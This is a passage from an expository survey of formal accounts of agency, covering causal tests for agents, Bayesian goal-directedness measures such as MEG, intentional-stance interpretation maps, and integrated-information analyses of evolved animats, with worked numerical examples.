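Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on whenever the temperature falls below 20 degrees, so the room keeps getting colder. Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat by itself as an agent, because it responds to the temperature but not to a change in what its own switch does. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapts, so they count it as an agent.

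They treat trained networks the same way. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its actions earn more reward. Suppose a network takes the mouse's place and learns to head right, and engineers then freeze its weights. If the cheese is later placed mostly on the left, the network still heads right and finds it in 30% of runs, while a retrained network would find it in 70%. On their account, the training process as a whole is an agent, but the policy the network has learned generally isn't.

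Even the frozen network can be called rational if we assume it values every outcome equally, because every policy is then optimal, including the one it has. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that any variable is an agent in this empty sense, so they reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for an agent whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock and the frozen network both fail this condition.

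Kenton and colleagues argue that the system to examine for goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created the agent. On this view, a network can lose its agency when training stops, which seems odd because it behaves the same way a minute before and a minute after. They admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

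In the comments on zac_kenton's post, the researcher Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt answered that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its agency is inherited from evolution, much as a thermostat's is inherited from its designers. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought an ant probably wouldn't.

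The problem with inherited agency is that it describes a larger system than the device in question. The thermostat and its engineers may together form an agent, but the engineers were agents already. A hammer would also pass the test, since its makers would have shaped it differently if nails were different. Judging the device alone is more useful for predicting what it will do once it leaves the factory. The frozen network, for example, heads right wherever the cheese is.

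A system with frozen weights can still adapt, though, because it can store what it learns elsewhere. The bandit algorithm from which Kenton and colleagues derive the backwards arrow is itself a fixed program. A simple version keeps a running average of the rewards from each arm, mostly picks the arm with the highest average, and occasionally tries the others. When the payouts change, the averages change, and so do its choices. The derivation holds whether the memory is a table of averages, a set of weights or a page of notes. A language model with frozen weights could adapt in the same way if it attempted a task twenty times with its earlier results in the prompt. MacDermott and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, accept that language models can learn some things from a prompt.

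Such a model has a single fixed policy that maps everything in the prompt to an action, but the same description fits the bandit algorithm, so it isn't enough to show that the model doesn't adapt. The difficulty is that physical systems don't come sorted into ordinary variables and mechanisms, as Carey also pointed out. Everitt referred him to the bandit derivation, which produces the sorting from a repeated game, but the result depends on what counts as one round. The frozen language model adapts from round to round if a round is a single attempt at the task, but not if a round is a whole conversation that starts with an empty prompt, because the model then starts every round in the same state. Rounds are also hard to define for people, who can change their policy after a single event, as a commenter noted in the longer discussion.

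It is therefore probably better to describe how and how fast a system adapts than to declare whether it is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring adaptation on different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They would measure how well a system adapts by its regret, the gap between its result and the best achievable one. After the cheese moves, the frozen network has a regret of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and a mouse that has relearned the course has a regret of zero.

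*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a continuum from programs that carry out a fixed procedure to systems that generate new policies while they run. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proposes a measure, in bits, of how much a system's observations over one period influence its actions over another. It also gives a variant for the system's choice of policy. This variant suits a bandit algorithm well, provided we have decided what counts as the algorithm's policy.

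Adapting well also requires information about the surroundings. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves this for almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions. Anyone who knows the optimal policies for every mixture of interventions on such a problem can reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. The proof uses the points at which the best choice changes. Suppose an experimenter leaves the cheese to its usual pattern in a fraction r of the mouse's runs and puts it on the left in the rest. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9r, so a mouse that knows r should head right only when r is above about 0.556. An observer who didn't know the cheese's usual pattern could divide 0.5 by 0.556 and learn that it is usually on the right 90% of the time.

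*General agents contain world models* (2025) concludes from similar results that researchers need not start by assuming an agent has a model of its world. They can measure its competence, and sufficient competence implies such a model.

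## Testing whether goals predict what a system does

People rarely run experiments before they treat something as an agent. Someone who has watched a mouse turn towards the cheese ten times out of ten can predict from what the mouse wants that it will do so again, without knowing anything about its muscles. Daniel Dennett built his intentional stance on this habit. He contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A system is then an agent to the extent that treating it as one predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

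In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answered the objection that this makes agency depend on who is watching. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if the data have a description shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anybody has found that description. For example, listing a mouse's routes through a hundred mazes turn by turn would take pages, while "the shortest way to the cheese" takes a few words. If that phrase reproduces most of the turns, the pattern is real even if nobody has noticed it. Researchers have since turned this idea into calculations, which differ mainly in what they compare the goal with.

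### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a goal with a mechanical rule. They describe a device directly, by which output follows which input. They describe an agent by the function it optimises, and derive its outputs from that. Any behaviour fits some description of either kind, so they compute which kind makes the observed behaviour more probable. If both start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

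P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the device rules. In the most general version, a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a rule ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Agents may make mistakes, so the calculation also averages over different error rates.

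They tried this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. Every goal on the list is to reach one of the balloons. A device uses a fixed table to choose its next move based on the type of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probability, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

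| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. The 66-step route also counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device description scored 64.5, where lower is better. The agent description scored 92.1 if it allowed only one goal, but 30.3 if it allowed occasional changes of goal.

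When only two kinds of description are compared, both can predict worse than chance, as they do for the random walk. Guessing among the four moves with equal probability would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description's score. The calculated 92% probability that the triangle is a device therefore means only that the device rules predicted its moves slightly better than the goals did.

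Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we suppose that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can play the board game Go at a high level just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Saying that it wants to win at Go takes one line, whereas a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of weights.

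But whether a system counts as an agent can depend heavily on how the observer measures simplicity. Suppose any computer program can count as a device description. One such program is a planner that takes a goal and works out the moves, so describing an agent as a device takes at most the length of the goal plus the length of that planner. The evidence for agency then can't exceed a fixed limit, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers sensibly propose doubling the length penalty on goals.

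### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the rival mechanical description with a uniform random guess. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system with policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max over π_m of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

D is a decision, |D| is the number of options, and Pa_D is the information on which the decision depends. The model policies π_m cover every attainable level of success, from the worst to the best. Each is as random as it can be while still reaching its level, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond a goal and a degree of skill. For a single decision in situation s, the model policy is

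π_m(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

At β = 0 the model picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right, with equal probability, and heads towards it in 80% of runs. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. With β = ln 2, the two exponentials are 2 and 0.5, so the model gives heading for the cheese a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit, and one that chooses a direction at random scores 0.

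A mouse that avoids the cheese in 80% of runs also scores 0.28 bits, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues intend MEG to measure how unlikely a performance is to be accidental, and consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently finding it. They note that one could give such cases a minus sign. Doubling the utility or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, since a longer task gives more chances to see evidence of a goal.

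When the goal is unknown, an observer can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a small neural network in a windy grid world with a cliff, where the reward lay in a goal region. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best policy's MEG for the official reward fell, because more policies would have done well by luck. The highest MEG found by the search stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behavior better than the official reward did.

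MEG can also be high for a system that doesn't adapt at all. The frozen network that learned to head right when the cheese was usually on the right scores a full bit under those conditions, because heading right is the best policy. If the cheese is then usually on the left, heading right becomes the worst policy, but the unsigned score is still a full bit. The score drops to zero, revealing that the network doesn't respond to the cheese's position, only if the cheese is on each side in half of the runs. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG depends on the conditions under which somebody observes the system, and they suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

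### Reading beliefs into a machine

A mouse that searches an empty corner may be acting sensibly on an outdated belief about where the cheese is. To capture such cases, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state of a system a probability distribution over something outside the system. We can treat this distribution as the system's belief if, whenever an input moves the system into a new state, the new state's distribution is the one that Bayes' rule derives from the old distribution and the input.

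One of their examples is a counter that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input. Suppose it adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails. We can interpret it as working out whether a coin lands heads two thirds or one third of the time, if we take a count of n to mean odds of 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of two thirds. Heads is twice as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so by Bayes' rule each head should double the odds, and adding 1 to n does that. A count of 2 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

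The same counter can equally well be interpreted as tracking whether a coin's bias is three quarters or one quarter. A count of n then means odds of 3ⁿ to 1, so a count of 2 means a probability of 90%. Nothing in the counter determines which interpretation is correct. The belief attributed to the counter may also be false, because the interpretation stays consistent even if there is no coin and a child is pressing the buttons in a fixed order.

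Virgo and colleagues show, however, that a finite machine can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible. Suppose a machine can move from any state to any other on any input. Bayes' rule permits only one new belief for each old belief and input, so every state the machine might move to must be assigned that same belief. All its states therefore share one belief, which no input can change.

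Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions to earn reward without seeing the full state of the world. A machine counts as solving one if its states map consistently to beliefs and its output in each state is the optimal action for the corresponding belief. They construct a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of a hidden condition. The machine switches from one action to the other at 0.1188. It never receives the rewards, and the rewards and hidden condition need not exist outside the interpretation.

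Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with Dennett's because they check whether an interpretation is consistent and do not compare how well different stances predict a system's behavior. Their definition does exclude some systems. The jumping machine would fail if it lit a red lamp in some states and a green one in others, because its single belief can justify only one fixed action. Virgo and Biehl's summary of the wider project, *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, therefore describes agency as only partly a matter of the observer's choice.

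Goals and beliefs can be hard to tell apart even when an interpretation exists. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an agent that needs to succeed only once. There is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and action A would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it hasn't succeeded and needs action B. If it can't tell which case it is in, it should choose B, because a second success would gain it nothing. An observer who ignored the earlier chance of success might wrongly conclude that the agent considers the 10% case more likely.

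### A goal for every behaviour

A difficulty for the intentional stance is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can make any system look rational by assuming that it values every outcome equally, as happened with the frozen network. We can also copy the behaviour into the goal, for example by assigning a pebble the goal of doing exactly what it does.

McGregor and colleagues prove a general version of this. Every system in their framework has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, and every deterministic system has one under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. They construct this interpretation by attributing to the system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. They regard this as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues, because it means that behaviour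 alone cannot distinguish agents from other systems.

A constant utility function is not a problem for MEG, because it always scores zero. If all policies earn the same utility, the most random policy is the uniform one, so the model predicts no better than chance. This answers two counterexamples from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025). In one, a mouse explores a grid that contains no cheese. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard object that random wandering is then indistinguishable from optimal pursuit, and that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. MEG does give all behaviours the same score in these cases, but that score is zero, which is right for behaviour that gives no evidence of a goal.

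Goals that merely describe a system's behaviour are harder to exclude. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, and the class of functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness towards variables other than the system's actions. They warn, for example, against scoring a language model on the text it outputs. Researchers have since scored language models on tasks with outcomes beyond the text, which is closer to what MEG requires.

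Orseau and colleagues rely on simplicity instead. A goal that lists every move is as long as a device rule that lists every move, so describing the system as an agent has no advantage over describing it as a device. In the balloon experiment, they also allowed only four goals. "Avoid walls" wasn't one of them, so the triangle that turned at walls couldn't have earned a good agent score for avoiding them. They argue, plausibly, that the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" is simple enough to make the goal of avoiding walls unnecessary, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

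One can also require behaviour to vary with circumstances, as Jørgensen and colleagues do when they define non-trivial agents. The interpretation maps have a weaker safeguard, which constrains how beliefs change, but McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot rank the permissible interpretations. They suspect the solution is to consider limits on memory and computation, since a real system could hardly store a belief about the disastrous consequences of every action it doesn't take.

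In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider any system that can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as inputs arrive. Virgo and colleagues accept that the attributed model may be trivial, so this covers simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model of the world. The observer also chooses which states are acceptable, but they say, citing Dennett, that the interpretation is not arbitrary, because it depends on real patterns in the system's dynamics.

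### How much depends on the frame

David Abel and colleagues draw a broader conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, treating adaptivity as a separate condition, and argue that checking each one requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

The boundary between a system and its surroundings is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we might define a learning program to include its random-number generator and whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers. That choice can change which policy counts as optimal for the program.

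We need a causal model to decide whether a system is the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, though we could still describe falling over as something the wall does. A bird flapping its wings seems different. Kenton and colleagues' formal test separates such cases, but its result depends on which variables somebody puts into the model.

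Abel and colleagues rely on the triviality problem in their argument about goals. We can credit a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees with the goal of outputting 20 degrees, or a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out these goals requires a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness. Their argument about adaptivity makes the same point as the frozen language model example, that a system's outputs can change while its policy stays the same.

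These arguments vary in strength. Two boundaries may pick out two different systems, one an agent and the other not, which wouldn't make the agency of either relative. Silly goals aren't on a par with sensible ones, because they predict nothing or take as long to state as the behaviour itself. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest selecting frames by their predictive or explanatory power, which would make the choice much less arbitrary. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

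Rajcic and Søgaard raise a harder problem about how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. In a simple grid, the same moves serve all three goals, so the goals get the same score. An experimenter can separate some of them by swapping the cheese for another kind or by feeding the mouse beforehand, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. If two mice race for the cheese, the score is also harder to compute, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits a system, and so cannot be an objective measure.

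That conclusion seems too strong, because how well a model fits a system is itself a fact. Once we choose the options, observations, utility function and baseline, the 80% mouse scores 0.28 bits whoever calculates it. Over many runs, somebody who bets on its next move by assuming it wants cheese will beat somebody who tosses a coin. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure it. But physicists have an exact rule for converting speed between frames, and nobody has found such a rule for agency. Until someone does, researchers should report their choices along with the score and check whether the result holds under other reasonable ones.

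### Same predictions, different mechanisms

We may predict a system's behavior well without knowing why it behaves that way. Suppose a toy mouse carries a card listing the best turn at every junction of ten mazes, while a live mouse smells the cheese and finds its own way. If both always take the best turn in those ten mazes, they get the same MEG. The card is useless in an eleventh maze, so testing more mazes would distinguish this toy from the live mouse, but it would not distinguish a toy whose card covered those mazes too.

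Ohmura and colleagues raised this objection against McGregor's approach. They add that an account cannot explain how mental processes work if it gives beliefs and desires no causal role. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent itself determines what it does. Debates about moral responsibility usually assume the last. The triangle that changed balloons would reach the second level at most. An observer cannot tell from its path whether the goals were its own or the experimenter's, and in fact the experimenter chose every move.

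MacDermott and colleagues partly agree. They say that working out the algorithm a neural network has learned might let researchers identify its goals in a way that holds up when conditions change, but they considered such methods too immature in 2024. Interpretation maps do use internal states, but Horibe and Suzuki call this work primarily descriptive because it starts from a successful regulator and doesn't explain how one arises.

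The objection matters more when we want to know whether a movement came from the mouse or from whoever wrote its card, because that depends on what caused the movement. A good prediction of what the mouse will do is enough for deciding whether to leave cheese on the kitchen table overnight.

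## Testing whether actions are caused from within

A live mouse and a toy mouse that follows a card can make the same moves, so we have to look inside them to find out what caused a move. Larissa Albantakis, Giulio Tononi and their collaborators have developed tests for this. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) suggest defining an agent as an open physical system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and can perform actions that originate inside it. The test for borders comes from integrated information theory, which Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. The test for actions uses a related method called actual-causation analysis.

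### Finding a border by cutting

Suppose a network has four on-off units, which are a sensor, two inner units A and B, and a motor. At each step, A turns on if B or the sensor was on, B copies A, and the motor copies B. To test whether A and B form a whole, we hold the sensor and motor in their current states and work out what A and B would do from each of their four possible states, treating all four as equally likely.

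If the sensor is off, A and B copy each other. When A and B are both on, B is certain to be on next because it copies A. If we replace the link from A to B with a coin toss, the probability that B will be on next drops from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Cutting the link from B to A also loses 1 bit. Every cut loses information, so the pair is integrated.

Adding the motor to the pair reduces the score to zero because the motor doesn't affect A or B, so cutting any influence from it to them changes nothing. Adding the sensor has the same result, since neither A nor B affects it. The border therefore runs around A and B alone. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, accept the odd consequence that an agent's sensors and motors technically belong to its environment. The border can also appear and disappear. While the sensor is on, A turns on regardless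 of what B does, so the link from B to A makes no difference and the pair scores zero.

The full calculation covers groups of units as well as single ones, and looks at the past as well as the future. For a group in its current state x,

φ(x) = min over past and future of [ max over Z of ( min over cuts of D(intact, cut) ) ]

Z is a set of units whose previous or next state the group constrains, and D measures how much a cut changes the probabilities of Z's states. For each Z, we find the cut with the smallest D, then choose the Z for which this smallest D is largest. We do this separately for the past and the future, and φ is the smaller of the two results. A group with φ above zero is called a mechanism.

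In one network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, when A is on, B is certain to be on next, and when B is off, C is 75% likely to be. Together, the states of A and B make both outcomes certain, so the pair constrains the future more than A and B do separately. The pair still isn't a mechanism, because its constraint on the past splits completely into one part for A and another for B.

All the mechanisms and their constraints make up the system's cause-effect structure C. The integrated information of the whole system is then

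Φ = min over cuts of D(C, C after the cut)

The minimum matters because a whole is only as unified as it is across the cut that changes it least. Two mice in separate cages score zero as a pair because a cut between the cages would change nothing, even though a cut through one mouse's brain would change a great deal.

Finally, we repeat the calculation for other sets of units, and for coarser descriptions that group several units or time steps. Many overlapping candidates may score above zero. The theory's exclusion principle picks the one with the highest Φ, on the grounds that this is where the system constrains itself most. Since each candidate is a particular set of units at a particular scale, the maximum is supposed to fix both the agent's border and its level. Φ falls to zero as soon as we add something with only a one-way connection, which gives the search a natural stopping point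 that Krakauer and colleagues' measures lack.

Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied the method to an on-off model of the fission yeast cell cycle in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*. The analysis confirmed what researchers already knew about the model's robustness and revealed causal borders they had overlooked.

### Tracing an action back

To study where actions come from, Juel and colleagues evolved "animats", simulated creatures that live at the bottom of a small grid. Blocks fall one at a time, and an animat moves left or right to catch some sizes and avoid others. Its brain has up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden units, all either on or off. Under each of three conditions, 50 populations of 100 animats evolved for 30,000 generations.

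| Condition | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Sensors | Populations reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 49 of 50 |
| Hard task | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 of 50 |

To find what caused a motor's state, they looked for the earlier events that this state makes more probable in retrospect. In the simplest case the causal strength is

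α = log₂ [ p(cause | effect) / p(cause) ]

An AND gate turns on only if both its inputs are on. When all input combinations are equally likely, the probability that both inputs were on is 1/4. If the gate is on, that probability rises to 1, so the causal strength is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If instead the first input was off and the second was on, the gate is off. Two of the three input combinations that leave the gate off have the first input off, so the probability that the first input was off rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the strength is log₂ (4/3), or 0.415 bits. The second input is wired to the gate but isn't a cause, because its being on did nothing to keep the gate off. For larger groups, the calculation again compares the whole with its parts after the least damaging cut.

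Juel and colleagues traced the causes of each action back up to 15 steps, stopping earlier if only sensors were left. A single step isn't enough, because a hidden unit may merely have stored the sensor's last reading. They divided the strength of each cause equally among the units involved and measured the hidden units' share.

Hidden units caused a larger share of actions in the one-sensor animats than in the others, both one step back and along the whole causal chain. This is because animats with half the sensory input have to compensate with memory. In the hard task, the direct causes involved more units than in the baseline, but the hidden units' share was much the same. The causal chains in both harder conditions were longer and more varied than in the baseline. Much of this would not be visible in a wiring diagram, since the density of connections to the motors hardly differed between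 conditions.

The one-sensor results come mainly from the 11 populations that learned the task well. Juel and colleagues also acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether the cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect. A more important limit for the toy mouse is that the method traces changing states through fixed wiring. If a toymaker built the list of turns into the wiring, the analysis would not trace the turns back to the toymaker. The method can be used to distinguish an action driven by the latest sensor reading from one driven by memory, but not to identify whose plan the animat is carrying out. In this case, the experimenters set the plan by deciding which blocks to reward.

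### An agent built from logic gates

Albantakis and colleagues used both methods to ask whether an agent can exist more fully at a higher level than at the level of its parts. Their animat had evolved to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which it did correctly 97.7% of the time. Its brain had two sensors, three hidden units and two motors. They then replaced each hidden unit and motor with a "black box" of 10 to 17 simple logic gates that did the same job in four small time steps. This gave 72 elements at the micro level and still seven at the macro level, where they recorded only the output gate of each box, once every four steps.

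The three hidden units correspond to 43 micro elements. At the micro level, Φ was only 0.032 because the weakest connection was a single link between two gates inside one box, and cutting it affected only those two gates. The same cut had a larger effect at the macro level, where it also weakened the effect of two of the units on the third. Φ was therefore higher for the three units than for the 43 elements. Albantakis and colleagues made all their cuts between micro elements, even when calculating Φ at the macro level, so that nobody could raise it by hiding a weak link inside a box.

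They then examined one move to the left, which requires the first motor to be on and the second off. At the micro level, each motor's output gate had its own cause on the previous step, with strengths of 2 and 0.415 bits, as in the gate example. Nothing at that step caused the combination, because the two gates shared no inputs. At the macro level, a joint state of one sensor and two hidden units caused the combination, with a strength of 0.35 bits. They conclude that only the macro level explains why the animat moved left, as opposed to why each motor did what it did.

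Part of this contrast may come from the time step. A macro step lasts four micro steps, long enough for signals from the shared units to pass through both motor boxes. Tracing back four steps among the gates would reveal those shared sources too. Causal strength in the micro trace peaks every four steps at the output gates of the boxes, which Albantakis and colleagues take as independent evidence that these gates matter. The peaks are a useful clue to where to look for a macro level, but one can find them using the micro description alone.

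The researchers also designed the boxes themselves, so the simulation shows that Φ can be higher at a macro level, but not how often this happens in systems not designed for it. They plan to study which environments would lead such layered brains to evolve.

### When the border moves

Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (2018), tested the method on three noisy units: a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E. Influence runs from E to S to M and back to E, and an extra link lets M act directly on S. They varied the strength of the extra link while keeping the main links at 1.

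When the link was weak, the whole loop had the highest Φ, so there was no separate agent. When it was strong, S and M had the highest Φ by themselves, but they were then almost blind to their surroundings. At a strength of about 1.1, the answer depended on the current state, and the border moved back and forth between the pair and the whole loop. Aguilera and colleagues think this in-between case looks most like agency, because a real agent engages with parts of the world and then disengages from them. They propose the measure

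A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

where ΔΦ is the pair's Φ minus the whole loop's, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. If ΔΦ is +0.1 half of the time and −0.1 the other half, A is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. If it alternates between +0.1 and +0.3, the pair always wins, and A is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

Aguilera and colleagues then evolved similar agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, with 36 strengths of connection to the environment. For most strengths, most of the 20 best agents had an A of zero. The clear exception was a strength of around 1, where most scored above zero. They speculate that the task there was possible but not trivial, so agents had to combine noisy signals over time. With stronger connections, agents could succeed just by reacting.

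The pattern is interesting, but it comes from a very small model and doesn't fit well with the definition proposed by Juel and colleagues, which requires a stable border. Aguilera and colleagues instead treat an unstable border as the mark of agency. Both start from the same Φ, so we can't tell which is right from the calculation alone. A can also be high simply because two candidates are nearly tied and noise keeps changing which one ranks first, whether or not the system is controlling the change.

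### Cost, axioms and identical behaviour

Calculating Φ takes an enormous amount of computation. The 43 micro elements of the animat's brain form about 8.8 trillion possible groups, and each candidate system can be cut in many ways. Albantakis and colleagues could not calculate Φ exhaustively for all 43 with the standard software, so they made use of the network's division into separate boxes. They could also skip any set in which some element has no path to another, because its Φ must be zero. But they couldn't rule out that a smaller set of gates, or some level between the gates and the boxes, has a still higher Φ. The claim that the maximum fixes the agent's level therefore remains unproven for this animat.

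The results also depend on the theory's starting principles, one of which is to count all starting states as equally likely, including states the system would never reach on its own. The defence is that these interventions reveal causal links that ordinary behaviour can hide, as locking off Mr Jones's sprinkler did. Another principle, exclusion, is harder to accept for anyone interested in collective agents. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) requires an autonomous entity to have a higher Φ than any smaller or larger set that overlaps with it. By that rule, an ant colony and its ants can't all be autonomous entities, so the theory would rule out collective agents before anyone had studied a colony. The 2020 study keeps this rule for consciousness but uses a weaker one for borders, which requires only that adding or removing any element lowers Φ. Under the weaker rule, a colony and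 the ants in it could each have a border.

The best-known objection concerns systems that behave alike. Albantakis evolved 50 populations of animats for 60,000 generations on the easy task of catching objects of size 1 and avoiding those of size 3. Thirteen reached a perfect score, six of them with feedback connections in their brains. She compares one of these six brains with one whose signals only travel forwards, from sensors to motors. Both animats play perfectly, so a purely behavioural test gives no reason to treat them differently, but the forward-only brain has a Φ of zero. She calls it a "cascade of switches" and counts only the one with feedback as a causally autonomous entity.

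Albantakis replies that this is the right result. She argues that whether a goal means anything to the system itself depends on what the system is rather than what it does. She chose the goal of catching small blocks, so an observer who attributes it to the animat is describing the task. She adds that feedback has practical advantages, since animats in a harder environment evolved more integrated brains, which need fewer parts for the same job. But she accepts that a forward-only network with enough parts and time could solve any task.

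The reply works for someone who cares where an action originated, but only if Φ measures origin, and this is the weakest part of the argument. A forward-only brain passes every sensor reading straight through, and the reading has no effect after a fixed number of steps, so in a real sense the brain's actions come from outside. Feedback lets past events influence actions for longer. This is a difference of degree, but a Φ of exactly zero for the forward-only brain makes it look like a difference in kind.

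*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the verdict can even depend on the hardware, because the theory is applied to the causal structure of the physical implementation rather than to the algorithm. A silicon chip with the same causal structure as a brain would get the same verdict as the brain. But the same program could get different verdicts on two differently built computers, even if it gave identical answers on both.

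### Two sets of laws in one system

Ohmura and colleagues, whose stricter standard for higher-level causes came up at the start, would reject the macro agent for another reason. The state of each black box is fixed by the state of its gates. Write x for the gates, v for everything else physical, and X = b(x) for the higher-level description. Even if a law for the gates mentions X, we can substitute b(x) for it:

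x_next = p(x, v, X) = p(x, v, b(x)) = p′(x, v)

X has dropped out, so Ohmura and colleagues call it an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the physical events without affecting them. They think better predictions at the higher level wouldn't change this. Albantakis and colleagues agree that the gates are enough to predict what the animat does, but reply that prediction is different from causation.

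Ohmura and colleagues give the higher level its own influence by adding something that the lower-level parts don't determine. Their system contains several functions, such as small neural networks, and a list of index numbers that combines those functions into an equation. Suppose function X adds 3 to a number, function Y doubles it, and the list combines them into an equation that holds only if their order doesn't matter. Doubling d and then adding 3 gives 2d + 3, while adding 3 first and then doubling gives 2d + 6, so the error is −3. Feedback control adjusts the functions until the error disappears, for example by changing Y's multiplier from 2 to 1.

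The system now rests until a separate rule changes the list. If the new equation says that X and Y should give the same result, there is suddenly an error of 3, and the adjusting starts again, although neither the functions nor the outside world had changed. In symbols,

x_next = p(x, v, error(c, x))

c_next = P(c, w)

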